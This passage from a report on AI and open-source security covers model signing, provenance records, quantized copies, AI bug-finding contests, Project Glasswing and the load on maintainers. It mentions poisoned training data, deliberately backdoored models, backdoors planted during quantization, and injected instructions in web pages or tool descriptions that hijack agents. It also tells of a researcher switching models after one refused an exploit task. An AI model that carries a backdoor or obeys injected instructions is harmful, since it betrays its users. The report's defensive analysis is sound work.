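These measures protect a model after training. When the library came out, Google said the guarantee holds as long as the training infrastructure is trustworthy and uncompromised. If an attacker has poisoned the data, the developer will sign the poisoned model in good faith. A dishonest developer can also sign a model with a deliberate backdoor, like the one Hubinger and colleagues built in the laboratory.

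Signing is still worth the small effort. Anyone who can alter a stored copy of an unsigned model can corrupt it, which is usually far easier than interfering with its training. If the model is signed, the attacker has to compromise the training process or the signer's identity instead, and investigators know whose systems to examine. But a signature is no reason to trust the developer or the data.

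Supporters of signing have three main answers, all of which are more developed as proposals than in practice. One is to sign datasets, which the format already allows because a dataset is also a collection of files. But developers lack a standard way to connect a signed model to the signed datasets used to train it. In April 2025, Maruseac and colleagues still listed dataset signing as a next step.

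Signing can also protect the model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's purpose, training data and limitations. If the card is one of the files in the model's folder, an ordinary OMS signature covers it, so any later change can be detected. Sigstore's *Model Transparency* describes a plan, not yet carried out, to put the card's contents into the signature as separate fields that software can read. With either method, a developer can still sign a card that contains false information.

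SLSA provenance for training would be the most informative of the three, because it comes from the training platform and so requires less trust in the developer. Google released experimental support for small models in 2023. The model-signing library does not yet produce signed provenance, but *Signing ML Artifacts*, a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, lists it as an aim for future releases. Researchers at Intel have gone further with Atlas, a framework that records each step in a model's life and uses special hardware to attest what ran. OpenSSF's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* (2025) calls Atlas an "emerging effort".

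Better formats will not help much if developers have no information to put in them. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the metadata of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face and found a training dataset declared for 7.1% of them. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to create an AI version of an SBOM for 97,940 of the site's more popular models. All the records had the required structure, but they often lacked information on limitations, safety risks and responsible use. Signing such a record would protect it from changes but would not add the missing information.

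Provenance records would mainly help after someone discovers a problem. If a popular dataset turned out to contain a planted backdoor, complete records would let a company find every model trained on it, much as an SBOM would have helped companies find Log4j. Even complete records would not prove that data is clean.

### Modified copies

Even when the original developer has done everything right, users often cannot verify where their model came from, because many run a modified copy. Anyone may download an open-weight model and train it further, merge it with another or compress it, which produces new files that the original signature does not cover. The Linux Foundation, a firm supporter of open models, conceded in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) that modified versions "can be difficult to trace". In the *Permissive-Washing* audit, 29.6% of the Hugging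 Face models named the model they were based on. Some of the rest are originals with nothing to name, but the label is voluntary and no signature backs it.

Quantization, the most common case for people who run models on their own computers, compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits into ordinary memory. A third party usually does this and can sign the new file, but the signature only proves who made it. A dishonest third party could insert a backdoor and still sign the file.

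A user could rule this out by compressing the signed original again and comparing the two files bit by bit. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined whether publishers disclose enough for users to do this. They took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, and excluded two that contained no model weights. None of the other 198 recorded everything the test required. This is partly because of how the test was defined, since it required a record of the software environment and GGUF has no field for one.

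Their attempt to rebuild eight files from four of these repositories is more encouraging. Using only what the model cards disclosed, they reproduced one file exactly. They then added two missing details, a compiler setting that affects rounding and a list of how much the publisher had compressed each part of the model. With these details, seven of the eight files matched on a standard PC processor. The eighth came from an older version of the software, and they never found the right settings for it.

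Publishers could therefore make most recent files checkable by recording a little more information. This would expose tampering by whoever compressed the model. But an attacker can design an original model that behaves well until someone compresses it, and the check would miss this because an honest rebuild would reproduce the bad behaviour exactly.

### The Coalition for Secure AI and SAFE-MCP

Companies that want to use these records also have to agree on what they should contain. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an alliance of technology companies formed in 2024, does much of that work. On OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2024), David LaBianca of Google said that OpenSSF develops the technical means of proving where a model came from, while CoSAI advises on the whole system around the model and works out what a company would want to prove. His example was whether a record should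 state the regions in which a developer was allowed to use the training data. The division is not strict in practice, since White sat on CoSAI's governing board while leading the OpenSSF group, and CoSAI has its own team extending SLSA to AI.

The working group has since moved beyond the models themselves. By the end of 2025 it had a team for automated bug-finding and another called SAFE-MCP, according to OpenSSF's *AI/ML Security Working Group*. SAFE-MCP catalogues ways to attack agents that use the Model Context Protocol to reach outside tools and data, along with countermeasures. An agent running a correctly signed model can still obey a malicious instruction hidden in a web page or a tool's description, and checking the model's files would not reveal it. OpenSSF's project list of June 2026 includes "SAFE-Framework" under the same working group. This project is probably SAFE-MCP under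 a broader name.

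## AI tools that find and fix vulnerabilities, 2023 to 2026

On 9 August 2023 the US military research agency DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a two-year contest to build programs that find and repair software flaws without human help. The prize money grew from $18.5 million to about $30 million. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft supplied technology, and OpenSSF advised on open-source software.

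The Linux Foundation's announcement, *OpenSSF to Support DARPA on New AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (2023), quotes Omkhar Arasaratnam, who had replaced Behlendorf as general manager three months earlier. Behlendorf was still at OpenSSF as chief technology officer, but public remarks by him on the contest, or on AI bug-finding in general, are hard to find. The contest was relevant to his case for audits, though. He had wanted $40 million a year for them because experts' time is scarce and expensive, and a program that did part of an auditor's work would make that money go further.

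### How a cyber reasoning system works

The contestants built cyber reasoning systems, which work in four steps:

1. The system searches for a possible flaw. One common method is fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash or misbehave.
2. It constructs an input that triggers the flaw. The contest called this a "proof of vulnerability".
3. It writes a patch.
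4. It rebuilds the program and tests whether the input still triggers the flaw and whether everything else still works.

Taesoo Kim, the Georgia Tech professor who led the winning Team Atlanta, said on an OpenSSF podcast that finding an input that proves a vulnerability is much harder than pointing at suspicious lines, which is fairly easy. The input has to get past every check on the way to those lines. The effort is worthwhile because developers stop using tools that raise too many false alarms.

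Kim's team distrusted language models at first and got through the semifinal mostly with older techniques. Around that time, it replaced meaningful names in code with nonsense and found that newer models could still follow the logic. The team then used models to get its older tools past obstacles. One of these tools, symbolic execution, treats the input as an unknown and works out which values would lead the program down a given path. It gets stuck at a hash function, which cannot be run backwards. A language model can recognise the function and replace it with a trivial substitute, so the analysis can continue.

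### The contest results

For the semifinal in August 2024, the organisers inserted flaws into copies of five real projects: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite3, and the Java programs Jenkins and Apache Tika. Nearly 40 systems then searched the code. According to DARPA (2024), the systems also found one bug in SQLite3 that nobody had planted. The top seven teams received $2 million each and a year to improve their systems for the final, which covered 54 million lines of code.

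| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | about 60 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The figures for the final come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Some reports say the teams found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%, because DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws and later corrected this to 63. The numbers found and patched, 54 and 43, did not change. One sentence on DARPA's page describes the 68% as a share of the flaws "identified", but it is the share of all 63 planted flaws. The teams patched 80% of the flaws they found.

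These totals combine the work of all the teams, so they do not show how much any one system would have found alone. Of the 18 real flaws, 12 were in Java code and six in C. The teams supplied patches for 11 of them, all in Java.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. In its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, this is the cost of one success, which could be a proof of vulnerability, a patch, an assessment of a bug report or a bundle of these. It includes computing and model use, but not the teams' two years of work or the labour of checking the real findings afterwards. The figure is not directly comparable with Behlendorf's estimate of $50,000 to $100,000 for an outside audit of Log4j, which is hundreds of times higher but covers a whole project, however many flaws the audit finds.

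According to the same presentation, total spending in the final was $359,000, or about $6,600 for each planted flaw found. That overstates the cost in one respect, since several teams often paid to find the same flaw. But the organisers had planted flaws to be found, while a search of a real project may cost just as much and find none.

### From the contest to real projects

OpenSSF wanted proof that the real bugs existed before anyone contacted the maintainers of the affected projects. It brought in the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, the non-profit that had priced the Log4j audit for Behlendorf. Woeste writes in *Hack to the Future* that the testers the fund chose reproduced 27 candidate bugs, more than the 18 DARPA had counted.

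Some of these bugs turned out not to be security flaws. The maintainers of the document library Apache POI, for instance, warn users to expect any type of error when it processes a file, so an input that causes an error doesn't necessarily reveal a security flaw. Ordinary code changes had already removed some of the other bugs.

Most of the contest systems depended on the contest's infrastructure, which made them hard to reuse. OSS-CRS, a framework that came out of AIxCC, gives such systems a common interface, limits what they spend and can run several of them together on an ordinary computer or in the cloud. OpenSSF accepted it as a sandbox project under the AI/ML Security Working Group in the second quarter of 2026 (OpenSSF, 2026).

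The teams have since found flaws that maintainers recognise. By Woeste's account, FuzzingBrain reported 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, of which maintainers confirmed 43 and patched 36. Team Atlanta used OSS-CRS to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, including PHP, and nine of the 25 had fixes. The team 42-b3yond-6ug found 12 in the Linux kernel and related components and ten elsewhere. These findings are better evidence than the contest scores because nobody planted the flaws and the maintainers had no stake in the result.

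Automatic patches need more caution. Diecks reports in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that the OSS-CRS researchers reviewed 630 AI-generated patches by hand and found 20–40% of them wrong, even though they had passed every automated check. A patch can block the one input that demonstrated the flaw without fixing the underlying mistake, or it can break something that no test covers. Choosing among patches from several systems reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The patch counts from AIxCC may therefore be somewhat too high, and patches from cyber reasoning systems still need human review.

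Google has begun to send maintainers patches along with bug reports. It connected its CodeMender agent to OSS-Fuzz, its long-running service for fuzzing open-source projects, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec. The fuzzer proves the flaw exists, and the agent looks for the cause and tests a fix.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a much larger effort, in which its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. They included a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and one in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon and wanted to give defenders a head start.

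Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the launch partners: Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Broadcom, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in model credits and donated $2.5 million to OpenSSF and its auditing project Alpha-Omega, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. In June it extended the partnership to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

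By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they or the model rated high or critical, mostly in their own software. Outsiders cannot check that figure. Anthropic's scans of open-source software are easier to follow, because it publishes running totals for them. On 2 November Anthropic (2026) gave these:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
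| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported to them, across 680 projects. The count will have missed some fixes, and many of the reports were recent.

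The security company VulnCheck was much more critical. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted just 217 fixes and compared them with all 37,966 candidates. Most of those candidates had never reached a maintainer, so nobody could have been expected to fix them. The 217 comes from Anthropic's public ledger, which lags behind the company's own totals. VulnCheck found only 15 new fixes in the ledger between September and November, while Anthropic's count of patched flaws rose from 421 to 629 over roughly the same period. Anthropic's figures would be more credible if the ledger matched its totals.

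VulnCheck also took about 1,650 entries marked "duplicate" as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matched another of Anthropic's own. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) concluded that part of the criticism is valid and part rests on a misreading.

The part about accuracy does hold up. Anthropic's 94.2% true-positive rate covers only findings that the outside firms reviewed, and it counts real bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the severity ratings that Claude and maintainers gave the same findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. In October, Anthropic launched an opt-in scanning service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. Of the first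 34 reports from the service that curl published, the project judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine.

### The cost to maintainers

Behlendorf correctly predicted in 2023 that AI would clog projects' reporting channels, but he expected attackers to do it, and many of the people responsible were probably seeking a reward or credit. Curl's seven-person security team received 181 reports in 2025, roughly as many as in the previous two years combined, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Finding More Bugs Than Open-Source Teams Can Fight Off* (2026). Curl closed its bug bounty, which paid for valid reports, in January 2026.

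The reports then got better. ISRG (2026), the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt, wrote that an AI-generated report in 2025 was probably worthless, but that one in 2026 most likely describes a real bug, even if it gets the severity wrong. SiliconANGLE's *AI-generated bug reports are turning into a nightmare for open-source maintainers* (2026) reported that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a member of the Linux kernel's security team since 2005, had noticed the same change by March.

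Better reports can mean more work for maintainers, who can close a worthless report quickly but have to deal with a real one. Reviewing one report takes between one and eight hours, according to OpenSSF's May 2026 e-book, written with the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF). At that rate, maintainers would need about 5,000 to 41,000 hours to review Anthropic's 5,087 reports alone, not counting the time to write fixes.

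Much of this effort is duplicated because people who run similar models on the same code find the same bugs. In the slides for his 2026 talk *Linux in the Land of LLMs*, Kroah-Hartman warned that others will see any bug found with a public online model, and that projects now treat such bugs as public knowledge. Running a model on one's own computer keeps the finding private, but somebody else can still find the same bug.

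Ordinary contributions have grown as well. *Security Learnings from the Open Source Front Line* (Olson, 2026) describes the last six-month release cycle of Valkey, an open-source database that Olson helps maintain. Commits rose by 55% and the volume of incoming code by 500%, so the average change has become several times longer. Not all of that code comes from AI, and Valkey does not merge all of it, but somebody has to review it.

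Valkey also uses AI to save its reviewers work. One model suggests possible bugs in the project's code, another tries to disprove them, and a human sees a report only if it comes with a reproducible crash. This has found 34 real bugs, including a memory error in the encryption code. It works because, as Kim said, a working trigger proves that a bug is real.

### When a fix reveals the flaw

Coordinated disclosure relies on secrecy, called an embargo, which ends when the fix appears in the public code. Anyone can then compare the old and new versions and work out what was wrong, while most users are still running the old one. This used to take skill and time, which gave users a chance to update.

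The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argued in August 2026 that AI agents have removed most of that delay. His website began to receive requests probing for a particular flaw about ten minutes after a fix became visible, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The requests tried to reach files outside the folder that a web server is supposed to expose. Automated scanners send such requests all the time, so the timing is weak evidence at best.

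His second test is more convincing. He gave his own agents a rough idea of the flaw, and they found a way to exploit it. Claude Fable refused the task, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone can download. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his conclusion that "just the rumour of a security issue" now seems to be enough. If he is right, a vague commit message no longer hides much, and even a notice that a security release is coming can help an attacker. Projects would have to publish the fix and the release almost together, and users would have to install it within hours.

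Kroah-Hartman's slides give a mean time to exploit of 63 days in 2018, five in 2024 and minus seven in 2026. A negative figure means that attacks begin, on average, before the patch is released. The slides cite no source for these figures. The numbers are also weak support for Madhavapeddy's argument, because an attacker who strikes before a patch exists cannot have learned about the flaw from the patch.

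### OpenSSF's advice

The e-book, written by OpenSSF's Christopher Robinson, David Wheeler and others, asks researchers to report flaws to maintainers privately and to state how they used AI. Each report should include an input that demonstrates the flaw, a proposed patch and a test that would catch the flaw if it returned, because "fixes are more important than findings". The advice is sound, but the OSS-CRS results suggest that maintainers still have to check AI-written patches carefully.

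Maintainers should publish a security policy, say what they require of AI-assisted reports, and provide a threat model, which describes the situations in which their software is meant to be safe. A threat model lets them reject reports of attacks that only work for someone who already controls the machine. Apache POI already had one, and Woeste concluded from the AIxCC findings that bug-finding systems should check a project's documentation before they report anything. The e-book recommends AI for reviewing code and sorting duplicate reports, but warns that merely telling a model to act as a security engineer made its code less secure in past studies.

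OpenSSF (2026) then published a guide called *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, arguing that attackers already use these tools, so developers need to find and fix their own flaws first.

### Is discovery outrunning repair?

CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) divides the work into scanning, triage, fixing and getting users to install the fix. AI has sped up scanning far more than the other stages. SRLabs (2026), a security research company, argues that the number of flaws found is a poor measure of success, because nobody is safer until the fix reaches running systems. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, wants AI companies to stop using open-source projects to show off what their models can find.

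On 19 August 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found, with the help of AI, the first of a set of flaws in PHP, the language behind much of the web. Within two days they had confirmed that it let a stranger run code on sites using Drupal or WordPress. According to the timeline quoted by Willison (2026), they informed the PHP project on 24 August, the project acknowledged the reports four weeks later, and patched versions came out on 21 October. This was within the customary 90 days, but another team with similar models could have found the same flaws during those two months. In response, OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) called for sustained investment in shared software.

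Jim Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, is more hopeful. In *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026), he expects models that both find and patch flaws to reduce maintainers' work, and reports that even Kroah-Hartman, at first a sceptic, had called some AI patches "pretty good". Some evidence supports this for organisations that have paid staff and control their own code. Anthropic reports in its May update that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox, and that business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a less capable public model. It also reports that some open-source maintainers had asked it to slow down.

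Vulnerabilities are clearly being found faster than they are fixed in projects that depend on a few volunteers. The shortage of attention that Behlendorf described after Log4Shell has shifted from finding flaws to fixing them, but most of the money has gone to finding them. Anthropic's credits can pay for writing patches as well as for searching, but they do not pay a maintainer to review the result. At Behlendorf's 2023 price of $200,000 a project, the $2.5 million for OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega would cover 12 projects, while Anthropic has sent reports to 680.
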